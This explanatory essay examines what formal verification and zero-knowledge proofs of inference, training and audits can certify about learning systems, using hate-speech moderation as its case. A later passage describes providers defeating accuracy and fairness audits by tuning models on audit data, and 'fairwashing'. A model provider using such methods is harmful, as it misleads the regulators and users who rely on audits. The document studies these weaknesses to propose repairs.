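# What formal checking of learning systems cannot certify: properties without a specification, and the case of hate-speech moderation

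## The argument and the terms it needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. It began in the 1960s with very small programs, and chip makers and software companies now use it on components whose failure would be expensive. More recently, researchers have tried to apply it to learning systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. They have also developed a related cryptographic technique, verifiable computing, which lets one party prove to another that it carried out a stated computation correctly, without the other having to repeat it.

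Both methods require someone to specify beforehand exactly what the proof should show. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argued that nobody can do this for some tasks, and gave the "correct" moderation of hate speech as their example. If they are right, better proof techniques will not be enough to certify that a platform moderated hate speech correctly.

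### A valid proof and an open dispute

Suppose a social media platform uses a classifier, a learning system that sorts posts into those to keep and those to remove. The platform has published a commitment to the classifier, a short cryptographic value that fixes the model without revealing it. The classifier removes a post that contains a slur, and the post's author appeals. The platform answers with a cryptographic proof that the model it committed to processed this post and returned "remove". The proof is valid, and the author does not contest it. They reply that they belong to the group the slur targets and used the word with pride, so the post was never hate speech.

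The platform and its proof are invented, but disputes of this kind are common enough. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on an Instagram post in which a drag performer applied a slur for gay men to themselves. Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) recounts that the company removed the post, then restored it after the Board brought it up, because its rules allow slurs when people use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way". If a classifier had made the decision to remove the post, a proof that it ran as declared would have been valid even though Meta itself called the decision an error. The Board decided five more cases about self-referential or positive uses of slurs in June 2026, according to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026).

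The proof does not address the complaint. Let *M* be the classifier with parameters θ, *x* the post and *y* the verdict. The platform has proved a predicate, or yes-or-no condition, which holds if the published commitment fixes θ and *M* with parameters θ returns *y* on *x*. The author disputes that *y* = *y\**, where *y\** is the verdict the platform ought to have reached, and *y\** does not appear in the predicate. If the platform had trained its classifier to leave such posts alone, it could have published an equally valid proof of the verdict "keep".

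The platform has therefore established computational integrity, which means that an output came from the declared computation on the declared inputs. The author is asking about normative correctness, which means that a decision is the one the platform ought to have made.

Whether a post is hateful may depend on a fact outside the post. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities regard reclaimed slurs, treats whether the writer identifies with a community that has reclaimed the word as essential context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of language models as moderators, has a prompt that defines reclaimed use as "an expression of pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity" and instructs the model to assume that the author is a member. A platform cannot assume that about everyone who posts. Even knowing whether the writer is a member might not settle the matter. *IYKYK*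 asked its annotators whether they would want a model to report each post, once supposing an in-group author and once an out-group author. Its reason was that people who understand what a writer meant may still have different thresholds for flagging it.

### Specifications, and what it is to meet one

A specification is a requirement stated precisely enough that a machine can decide, or a proof can show, whether a system meets it. It is usually written as a formula, φ. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith illustrated the idea with a milk round in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). The specification might require one delivery at each store over the shortest total distance. It states only the required result, while the program lists the turns and stops. Formally verifying that a system *M* meets φ, written *M* ⊨ φ, means proving that φ holds of *M* on every input the specification covers,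 whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried.

The definition says "decide, or a proof can show" because a property that no algorithm can decide for every program may still be provable for a particular one. Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, shows that every non-trivial property of input-output behaviour is undecidable in this sense. Most formal verification consists of proving such properties of particular programs.

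For learning systems, Jeannette Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposed adding a term to the formula and writing the task as *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, where *P* is the property and *D* describes the data, including data not yet seen. The added term limits the proof to the kinds of data that will occur in practice, because nobody wants to prove a property for all conceivable data. But *D* then needs its own specification, and Wing asks how anyone can trust that specification, since it may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model.

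This is one case of a more general problem: a system can meet the wrong requirement. Smith's example is a program for factoring. Someone specifies that, given a number *C*, the program must produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. They write the program, prove that it meets the specification, and try it on 14. They expect 2 and 7 but get 1 and 14, even though the proof is correct. They amend the specification to rule out 1, but a program that answers −1 and −14 still meets it. Each repair is easy here because the person recognizes a wrong answer on sight and others are unlikely to disagree.

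### Where the claim comes from

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make their remark about hate speech in one sentence of a paper that mainly argues against generality, the ambition to build AI systems that do everything. They complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist has. They argue that specialised modules are easier to test, secure and replace. Such modules can also be specified, by which they mean that one can say what a module is for and what it cannot safely do.

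El-Mhamdi and colleagues start with a looser notion than the one defined above. It begins with documentation, such as the "model cards" that developers publish alongside a model. It then extends to type systems, which allow a compiler to prove, before a program runs, that a module respects declared constraints. They are rather hopeful about verifiable computing, which comes last, and expect that regulators could demand proof that a company trained its model on legally obtained data, and that the company could supply it without disclosing other proprietary data.

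They write that verifiable computing for machine learning will stay restricted to characteristics that can be "humanly specified". These include the integrity of training and of inference (running the trained model), but not "correct" hate speech moderation (the quotation marks are theirs).

The boundary is less clear than the two examples suggest, because the paper's favourable example also depends partly on judgments that are hard to specify formally. Lawyers argue about whether a company obtained its data legally, and the paper's explanation of this requirement excludes "error-prone" data, which is hardly a formal condition. A cryptographic proof could show that the training data matched a list, or contained nothing from a list of forbidden works, but someone would still have to draw up the list and defend it.

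For such tasks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend specifying how contested decisions get made, much as a constitution sets out how a legislature may change the law. They do not conclude that people should give up on specifying the tasks.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A formal check establishes only that a system meets a stated specification φ.
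2. For the check to certify a property that people care about, someone must state φ, and people must be able to endorse it as capturing that property.
3. For some properties that matter, no such φ is available.
4. So those properties escape formal checking.

Step 1 is close to a definition, so few people would dispute it. If the other two premises also hold, the conclusion follows, but its strength depends on what "available" means. If it means that nobody has yet produced a suitable φ, the conclusion describes the present state of research and might not hold next year. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use "necessarily" and "inevitably", so they need the stronger claim that nobody will ever produce one.

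Premise 2 requires two things that are easy to confuse, that people write φ and that they endorse it. A platform could train a second model to imitate the verdicts of human moderators, then require its classifier to agree with that model on every post of up to a thousand characters. Nobody wrote the content of this condition, which is encoded in millions or billions of learned parameters. Yet the condition is precise, and a machine can check whether the classifier meets it on any given post. If the argument required only that people be unable to write φ, this would be a counterexample.

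Endorsement is harder to get. A platform could specify, in a single line, that its classifier must remove every post containing any word on a fixed list. People would have written this φ, and an engineer could prove that a system meets it. But the author of a removed post would have no reason to accept it as an account of hate speech, and many people with no stake in the case would also reject it. The argument therefore rests mostly on endorsement, and logic does not determine whose endorsement is needed. The platform's is easy to get, but requiring everybody's would probably rule out a specification of anything controversial, including many laws that courts apply every day.

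Premise 3 is where most of the disagreement lies, and it has at least three readings.

On one reading, the condition exists but is too long. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this length by Kolmogorov–Solomonoff complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given job, which here is to decide whether any given program meets the specification. They report a conjecture that for many tasks this program would exceed a million lines of code, and note that the AI Act runs to 144 pages and is still far from formal. A complete rule on slurs would have to cover each word in each language and community, and would go out of date. For example, the Oversight Board considered a video that repeats "chamar", historically a derogatory caste term in India. Dalit communities have reclaimed the word over roughly the past decade, so a rule that was accurate before that change would now remove the wrong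 posts.

Another reading is that people know the condition but cannot put it into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, in a line El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote when they discuss automation, "we can know more than we can tell". Members of a community may hear at once whether a speaker is using a slur with affection, but be unable to say what they are responding to.

In other cases, people may be able to state conditions well enough but disagree on which one is right. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat content moderation as a typical example, and add that people may be unsure even of their own preferred specification. Two moderators could accept every fact about the person who wrote the removed post, including that person's pride, and still disagree on whether the word belongs on a public feed.

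The readings call for different remedies. Machine learning might supply a condition that is too long to write out, and perhaps one that people can only show by example. Whether it could help when people disagree is much less clear, because a model trained on conflicting verdicts has to resolve the conflict somehow, and the losing side can object to how it does so.

### Smith, Fetzer and Wing

People worried about whether a precise statement captures what they meant before machine learning existed. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Perlis and Lipton, 1979), an attack on program verification, has as an epigraph a challenge from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asks how someone who offers a precise definition of logical correctness intends to show that it is the same as another person's vague intuitive feeling for it.

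Smith gave the best-known statement of the problem in a talk for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The programs had worked as designed, but the designers' model of the world did not include that reflection. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have helped, because it compares a program with a specification, and the same people write both from the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since made much the same point from accident records. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson says that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

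Smith's paper is partly out of date. Smith put the reach of verification at programs of a few hundred lines, and engineers have since verified compilers and an operating-system kernel. The gap between specification and intention has not closed in the same way. The moonrise is in one respect an easier case than the slur, because once the officers at Thule knew about the moon, nobody thought the alarm had been right, and the engineers knew what to fix. With the slur, people can know all the facts and still disagree. Smith saw this difficulty, and describes a chain of interpretation in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, and so on down to a technician whose program must distinguish two volts from four. If being correct means doing what was intended, Smith asks, "whose intent matters?" That question bears more directly on hate speech than the moonrise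 example does.

The philosopher James Fetzer's objection was different from Smith's. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures that can be reasoned about deductively, from programs, which act as causes inside physical machines. He argued that no proof about an algorithm can guarantee what a program will do. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter with ten signatories, that Fetzer had set up a straw man, since researchers in the field did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, was more patient with both sides. He attributed the problem to the gap between any mathematical model and the thing it models, and saw no reason to think the gap was worse for computers than for the rest of applied mathematics.

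Barwise seems to have the better argument, and in any case Fetzer's gap is not the one that matters for the removed post. The poster's complaint would stand even if the platform's hardware executed the classifier exactly as the mathematics describes. Testing can also narrow Fetzer's gap. Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks the objection works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether, and lists what engineers still test in seL4, the verified kernel. Most of the items are predictable, such as unverified configurations and timing, but one is a check that the kernel's programming interface "is what was intended", which is Smith's problem rather than Fetzer's.

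Wing applied the point to machine learning, more cautiously than El-Mhamdi and colleagues did five years later. Wing wrote that some properties people want from AI systems, such as transparency and ethics, "have yet to be formalized or may not be formalizable", so verification will be "limited to what can be formalized". This leaves open whether the obstacle is temporary. Wing's remarks on fairness suggest another way premise 3 could be true. Researchers have many reasonable formal definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible with each other, so an engineer can prove that a system meets one of them without showing that it was the right one to choose.

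## What a proof of computation establishes

In the invented appeal, the platform proved that the classifier it had committed to processed the post and returned "remove". Cryptographers call this verifiable inference. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the usual exchange, in which the provider returns each output with a proof and the person who submitted the input checks the proof against the published commitment. Here the platform is the prover, and whoever checks the proof is the verifier, who might be the post's author, a regulator or a court.

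The construction is worth following step by step, because it shows which facts enter the statement that the platform proves.

### From a network to equations

The proofs work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, a system called a finite field. Sums and products wrap round when they reach the prime, as hours do on a clock. Neural networks mostly compute with fractions, so the prover first quantises the model, multiplying each weight by a fixed factor and rounding. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a proof system for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, used a factor of 2¹⁶, which turns a weight of 0.3 into 19,661. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this rounding only slightly raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.036 to 7.049.

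Next, the prover commits to the quantised weights, using a method that makes it infeasible to find other weights with the same commitment. Sun and colleagues took about nine minutes to commit to the same Llama model, and the resulting file was 8 megabytes. A platform would do this once for each version of its classifier.

The prover then writes the network as equations. A neural network's computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which uses only addition and multiplication and so can be translated directly. The nonlinear functions between these multiplications, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, have no convenient form in a finite field. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the computational overhead and lost precision of such proofs to these functions and to the need to imitate real numbers.

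### Sumcheck, worked by hand

For the matrix products the prover uses sumcheck, a protocol for convincing someone of the total of a long sum without making them add it up. Take *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy* and work modulo 97. The prover claims that the values of *g* at the four points where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 11. (They are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true.)

1. The prover adds up over *y* only, leaves *x* as a variable *X*, and sends the result, 7*X* + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
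2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and works out 7 × 5 + 2 = 37. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 37.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*), which is 11 + 15*Y*. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and works out 11 + 15 × 4 = 71.
5. The verifier computes *g*(5, 4) directly. It is 1 + 10 + 60 = 71, so the verifier accepts.

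This saves no work with two variables, but with thirty the sum has about a billion terms, and the verifier needs only thirty rounds and one evaluation of *g*.

If the prover falsely claims that the total is 12, the honest first message, 7*X* + 2, fails the first check. The prover must instead send a line such as 8*X* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, and these meet at 0. If the verifier picks any of the other 96 numbers, the prover must defend another false claim. At 5, the prover must show that the remaining sum is 42, when it is 37. To do so, the prover might send a second false line, 11 + 20*Y*. At the challenge 4, this line gives 91, but the verifier's own evaluation gives 71, so the verifier rejects the claim. Because the prover has to send each line before seeing the challenge, the chance that the verifier accepts the false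 total is at most 2 in 97. The field in zkLLM has about 2²⁵⁴ elements instead of 97, which makes the chance negligible.

To apply this to a matrix product *C* = *AB*, the prover treats each matrix as a function of its row and column numbers, written in binary, and extends that function to a polynomial, much as *g* extends the table 1, 1, 3, 6. The verifier picks a random point (*u*, *v*), and sumcheck establishes that

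*C*(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *A*(*u*, *i*) · *B*(*i*, *v*).

Proving a product this way takes less work than computing it. In the last step, unlike in the toy example, the verifier cannot evaluate the weights' polynomial because it does not have the weights. The prover instead supplies the value, with a short proof that it agrees with the published commitment. The prover repeats the process for each layer, working backwards from the verdict, until the only remaining claims are about the weights and the post.

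### Table lookup

For the nonlinear functions, both parties agree on a public table of permitted input and output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in the secret computation appears in it. A tiny table for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero would hold (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the network used (−1, 0) once and (2, 2) twice. The prover folds each pair into a single number with a random multiplier, which gives a secret list *S* and a table *T*. Everything in *S* comes from *T* exactly when there are counts *m* for which

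Σᵢ 1/(*X* + *S*ᵢ) = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ/(*X* + *T*ⱼ).

Here the counts are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 2. A pair that breaks the rule, such as (−1, 1), would add a term on the left that no counts could match on the right. The verifier tests the equation at a random value of *X*, again using sumcheck for the sums.

Some functions take too wide a range of inputs for one lookup table. Language models, for example, use exponentials to set how much each word influences the others. Sun and colleagues split each exponential's input into five segments, processed them separately and multiplied the results, which works because *e*^(*a*+*b*) = *e*^*a* · *e*^*b*. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) also uses lookup tables but proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the values passed between layers. The proofs for a twelve-layer model total about 83 kilobytes.

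### What the verifier is entitled to conclude

Cryptographers ask for three properties, for which *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the standard definitions. Completeness means an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, someone who had never seen the weights could have produced messages that look the same. Practical systems add succinctness, which means the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation. Sun and colleagues' proof for the 7-billion-parameter model is 183 kilobytes and takes 2.4 seconds to verify.

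All of these properties are relative to a statement. For inference, the statement is:

*There exist weights w such that Commit(w) = c and f_w(x) = y.*

The commitment *c*, the post *x* and the verdict *y* are public, the weights are secret, and *f* is the quantised network. A proof of computation concerns a single run, unlike formal verification, which covers every input within a specification.

Proving the statement does not establish that *y* is right. Wang defines a breach of integrity as a verifier accepting some *y* that differs from *f_w*(*x*), so the correct output is, by definition, whatever the committed weights produce. If the platform sets the weights of its classifier's last layer to zero and adds a constant that favours "keep", the classifier will keep every post, including one that calls for a massacre. The platform can still commit to these weights and produce a valid proof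 of each verdict. It could also reverse the sign of a good classifier's output and prove every reversed verdict.

Because completeness holds for all weights, good or bad, a valid proof carries no information about whether the weights are good. Zero knowledge also prevents a verifier from judging their quality by studying the proof for hints about the model.

A proof of computation shows the user whose post was removed that the platform did not invent the verdict after the appeal arrived. If the platform publishes one commitment for all its users, it also cannot secretly run a harsher model on this one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related abuse called fairwashing, in which a provider runs a biased model for users and substitutes an unbiased one during an audit. A commitment makes that much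 harder. A user who suspects personal targeting might care more about being judged by the same model as everyone else than about the platform's view of slurs.

A proof about a classifier's inputs can show where they came from, but not that they are true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a system can prove that it fetched a weather report from a named website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, a platform could prove that its classifier read the profile of a post's author, but the profile might still misstate who the author is.

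Even computational integrity has to be specified. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026), a system for proving the responses of commercial language models, needed eleven companion specifications, covering such things as hidden prompts, the rule for choosing each word and the conditions for stopping. Song also objects that systems like zkLLM prove facts about an integer copy of the model, while the provider serves the floating-point original. The two can diverge on long texts or where the model is nearly tied between outputs. A platform might therefore remove a borderline post based on the original's output but be able to prove only that the copy's output was "keep".

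### Proofs of training

For the integrity of training, the corresponding statement is:

*There exist data D and weights w such that Commit(D) = d, Commit(w) = c and Train(D, w₀, s) = w.*

Here *w₀* is the set of starting weights and *s* holds the settings, including the order of the examples and any random seed. At each step, a training program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the weights. These operations again consist of matrix products and nonlinear functions, so similar methods apply. The prover also has to show that each step begins with the weights produced by the previous step.

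Unlike a signed declaration, such a proof shows that *w* is the result of training on *D* from *w₀*, so the developer cannot have added other data during training. The commitment *c* also appears in the inference statement, so a verifier can combine the two proofs and conclude that the verdict came from a model trained on *D*.

The statement does not establish that the data is good, since the labels are just numbers in *D*. If the annotators marked every reclaimed slur as hateful, the classifier will probably learn to do the same, and the proof of training will still be valid. It would also be valid if someone had swapped all the labels. The statement does not cover who the annotators were, what instructions they had, or which posts the developer left out. It also does not cover where *w₀* came from. Developers often start from a model that somebody else trained, and a proof of the final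 stage does not verify anything before it.

### Could a developer prove that its data was lawful?

The proof of lawful training data that El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose would have to rely on a list that somebody has drawn up. It might show that every item in *D* carries a valid digital signature from a licensor on an approved list, or that no item matches an entry in a register of works whose owners have refused permission. This would help a regulator considerably, because a prover could establish either condition without revealing the dataset, and the proof of training would stop the developer from secretly training on unlicensed data outside *D*.

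People make the legal judgements when they compile the list and the register. They have to decide whether a licensor owned the works it signed for, whether the licence extends to training, and whether an exception in copyright law makes a licence unnecessary. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want to exclude sensitive data, so someone must decide whether a post about its writer's illness counts as sensitive. Someone must also define "matches". An exact comparison would miss a copy of a novel with one comma moved, while a looser one needs a similarity threshold, which a court might set differently.

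The suggestion therefore works for provenance, but it extends to lawfulness only if some authority supplies the legal conclusions as data. Courts and licensing bodies can do this for copyright. A platform could do something similar for hate speech by proving that its classifier agrees with a board's rulings on a published list of posts. Each proof would be only as good as the copyright register or board rulings it relies on. The two cases seem to differ mostly in how readily people accept the authority, and very little in the cryptography.

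### What the proofs cost

Published proving times vary widely, even for one system. Sun and colleagues reported 620 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anchuri and colleagues later ran the published code on a consumer graphics card and measured 388 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a study of where the overhead arises, reports a measured time of 47.8 seconds at 2,048 tokens, excluding one-off set-up. The hardware and what was counted differ, so none of these figures is a standard time for a proof.

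Newer systems are hard to compare with zkLLM because they prove different things. *Sable* (2026) aims at bit-exact inference, in which the proof matches the model's output to the last digit, but it does not have a zero-knowledge mode yet. FlashProve-Next checks a random sample of the computation. The best-known system for training is Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024). *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports how much computation Kaizen needs per step, and *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, the zkLLM group's project page at the University of Waterloo, gives a figure for the group's own training system.

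| System | Task | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured it | one run, 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds, 249 times the plain run |
| *Sable* | one run, about 4,000 tokens | 92 seconds, after a one-time 24-minute compilation |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | sampled check of one response, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds |
| NanoZK (Wang) | one run, 124 million parameters | about 14 minutes (projected) |
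| Kaizen, as Arun and colleagues report it | one training step, VGG-11 (an image classifier) | about 15 minutes |
| University of Waterloo | one training update, 10 million parameters | about 1 minute |

The overhead of proving a computation has fallen quickly. In 2025 Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least ten thousand times as much work as running it. Song reports that FlashProve, an earlier system by other researchers, takes 71 to 93 times as long as a production server needs to read the prompt. A large platform still could not feasibly prove every moderation decision, but it would only need to prove the ones that users appeal, and an appeal can wait a few minutes.

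Training remains much harder to prove. At 15 minutes a step, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months to prove if the prover handled the steps one after another. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system for proving the training of large language models, which Sun and colleagues thought in 2024 might be impractical altogether. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* measured 44.7 seconds for VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning, on a 13-billion-parameter model with a text of only 64 tokens. The time and expense of proving are therefore a passing obstacle, and they have no bearing on the hate-speech argument, because a free and instant proof would establish the same statement.

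### Cheaper checks and what they give up

A weaker guarantee takes much less computation. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider commit to the trace of a run, the list of all its intermediate values. The verifier picks an output value at random, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated values works badly because the traces of two models often differ only in the late layers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds.

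This method catches a provider who ran a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces that would pass, and failed in about 3.5 million path checks on the Llama model. They leave open whether the method can stop a provider who tampers with a language model's output in subtler ways. They argue that this problem disappears for models with only two possible outputs, where a cheating provider can only flip the answer. That would include a classifier that returns only "keep" or "remove". However, the check reveals some of the weights, which a platform may refuse to disclose for fear of helping people evade its classifier.

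FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, *k* random checks miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. With σ at one half, 105 checks miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing once. There is no guarantee if less than half of the computation is bad. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the words in every response and still pass. Song chose the defaults to catch providers who cheat to save money, for instance by substituting a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation.

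Those settings suit moderation poorly. Suppose a language model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning about a post and then one token with the verdict. If a platform changed only the verdict, it would alter about a thousandth of the output, and 105 random draws would include that token about one time in ten. Song lists small tampering of this kind among the things the system does not prevent. An appeals process would have to check the verdict token every time.

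Arun and colleagues' Verde instead uses refereed re-execution. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers differ, a referee has them compare hashes of their intermediate states to find the training step where they diverged, and then the single operation within it. The referee repeats only that operation to determine who was wrong. This works only if honest providers get identical results. On different hardware they often do not, because the order of additions can vary and rounding makes (*a* + *b*) + *c* differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library that fixes the order of operations, which slowed a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60 per cent. The total overhead, including the duplicate run, is less than tenfold.

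Verde's guarantee holds only if at least one provider is honest. *VeriLLM* (2025) similarly requires only one honest verifier, who reruns randomly chosen parts of the computation, and it falls back on zero-knowledge proofs if there is a dispute. To meet such a condition, a moderation platform would have to give its classifier to an outside firm that users trusted. Song raises the same objection for commercial language models, whose owners keep the weights private.

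Secure hardware avoids that difficulty by running the program in an isolated part of the chip, which signs a statement of what it ran. The weights can stay secret, and nobody has to repeat the work. The verifier must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that nobody can extract secrets from the chip by observing it from outside. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by the consultancy noze, notes that this option is available now, but that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100, a processor common in data centres, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters in an appeal because the platform under suspicion may own the building where the chip is running.

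## What certificates of accuracy, fairness and robustness establish

A platform can prove which model it ran without showing that the model is any good. Cryptographers have extended the same methods to prove claims about how a model behaves. The prover still commits to the weights, but the predicate now states, for example, that the model makes few errors, treats two groups of users alike, or gives the same verdict when someone rewords a post. Such predicates can reject some of the useless classifiers that a proof of inference accepts. Each also depends on something people supply, such as a set of labels, and disputes over hate speech are usually about that input.

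### Accuracy against a set of labels

To certify accuracy, an auditor collects *n* posts, attaches a label *ℓ* to each, and sets a tolerance *t*. The classifier *M* passes if

(number of posts *x* in the audit set with *M*(*x*) ≠ *ℓ*) / *n* ≤ *t*.

With 1,000 labelled posts and a tolerance of 5 per cent, the platform proves, without revealing the weights, that its committed classifier disagrees with the labels on at most 50 posts.

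The predicate contains *ℓ*, the label somebody chose. A user whose post was removed would want it to contain *y\**, the verdict the platform should have reached. The labels are therefore the specification. If the annotators marked a drag performer's use of a slur as hateful, removing the post counts as correct and keeping it counts as an error. This kind of specification is attractive because someone only has to label a thousand cases, and nobody has to define hate speech in words. The proof then treats those labels as correct.

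Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If one post in a hundred is hateful, a classifier that keeps every post is 99 per cent accurate and easily passes the audit. An auditor who wants to reject this classifier has to use a more specific measure, such as the share of hateful posts it removes.

General-purpose systems allow such requests. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) introduced ZkAudit, in which the developer first supplies a proof of training. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns its value with a proof. The auditor learns that value and the model's architecture, but nothing else about the model or data. Other systems build the requirement into training. Allen and colleagues describe Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a developer trained a decision tree (a classifier that sorts inputs by a series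 of simple tests) under fairness constraints.

### Passing the audit and failing afterwards

An accuracy proof covers the posts in the audit set, but users care about the posts they will write next month. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy can differ between audit data and new data. They acted as a dishonest provider who sees some or all of the audit data before committing to a model. In one experiment, their model could pass an audit that required 99 per cent accuracy but was right on only about 30 per cent of fresh examples from the same distribution. They also beat fairness audits, with a gap between men and women that was close to zero on the audit data and close to the maximum on new data.

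They did this without breaking any cryptography. The proofs were valid because the audit set is part of the statement being proved, but the conclusion people would draw from them was false. A proof of training would not have exposed the provider. Luck and colleagues also tried standard statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data, but these did not reliably expose the provider either. Most of the evidence comes from decision trees on public datasets about subjects such as credit and crime. The results for neural networks are only preliminary, but they point the same way.

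The paper's running example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims but still wants to pass an accuracy audit. A platform could have a similar motive if a regulator tested it on a published set of hateful posts and leaving most other posts alone was cheaper.

Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three, including Confidential-PROFITT, were vulnerable as described. The other three would be vulnerable if the auditor used a public dataset, a possibility discussed in the papers that present them. The schemes that withstood the attack prove only how the model performs on the chosen audit data or on queries that users have already sent.

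### Committing before the test

The repair is to have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws examples at random and reveals them. The provider then proves that the committed model meets the predicate on those examples. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes under this order will also have the property, within a small margin, on the distribution the examples came from. They could not extend the repair to differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one person in its training data, because the provider necessarily chooses that data.

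*zkLLMPoT*, published three months later, applies the same order to large language models. Its name stands for "proof of training", but it leaves the steps of training out of the proof altogether and tests the finished model:

1. The auditor announces a score to compute and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer fixes the equations for the model and the score, and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
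4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting score, using sumcheck and table lookup as before.
5. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the score is in range.

The score is usually the model's loss, which measures how much probability it assigned to the wrong answers. The auditor can use another score instead, such as the difference in loss between two groups' texts or a toxicity score. Because the proof covers one run of the model, the computation it requires does not depend on how long training took.

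*zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds on a 512-token text for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Verification takes less than half a second. These times cover only selected operators (the main building blocks of the network) and are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, so nobody timed a complete proof for a real model on real text. They also exclude the initial commitment, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. If 512 tokens hold ten short posts, auditing one of the smaller models on 10,000 posts would take roughly 11 to 16 hours at the reported speeds, which is tolerable for a yearly inspection.

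The paper describes a certificate as evidence about one stated objective on the auditor's chosen texts, and says it "should not be read as a broader guarantee" about the model's safety or fitness for a particular use. Each new task also requires a separate set of examples to calibrate the acceptable range.

Commitment alone does not justify a conclusion about future posts, because the auditor must also sample well. Testing a model on the hardest cases from last year's appeals, for example, does not show how it will perform on future posts in general. The audit data also cannot be reused once the developer has seen it. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors could gather fresh data regularly, test continuously on users' queries, or use further cryptography to keep the test hidden. For moderation, fresh data needs new labels, so somebody has to judge thousands of new posts for every audit.

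### Sampling error and contested labels

How many posts are enough? Suppose the auditor draws *n* posts independently and at random after the platform has committed. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that the error rate in the sample differs from the true error rate by δ or more:

chance ≤ 2*e*^(−2*n*δ²).

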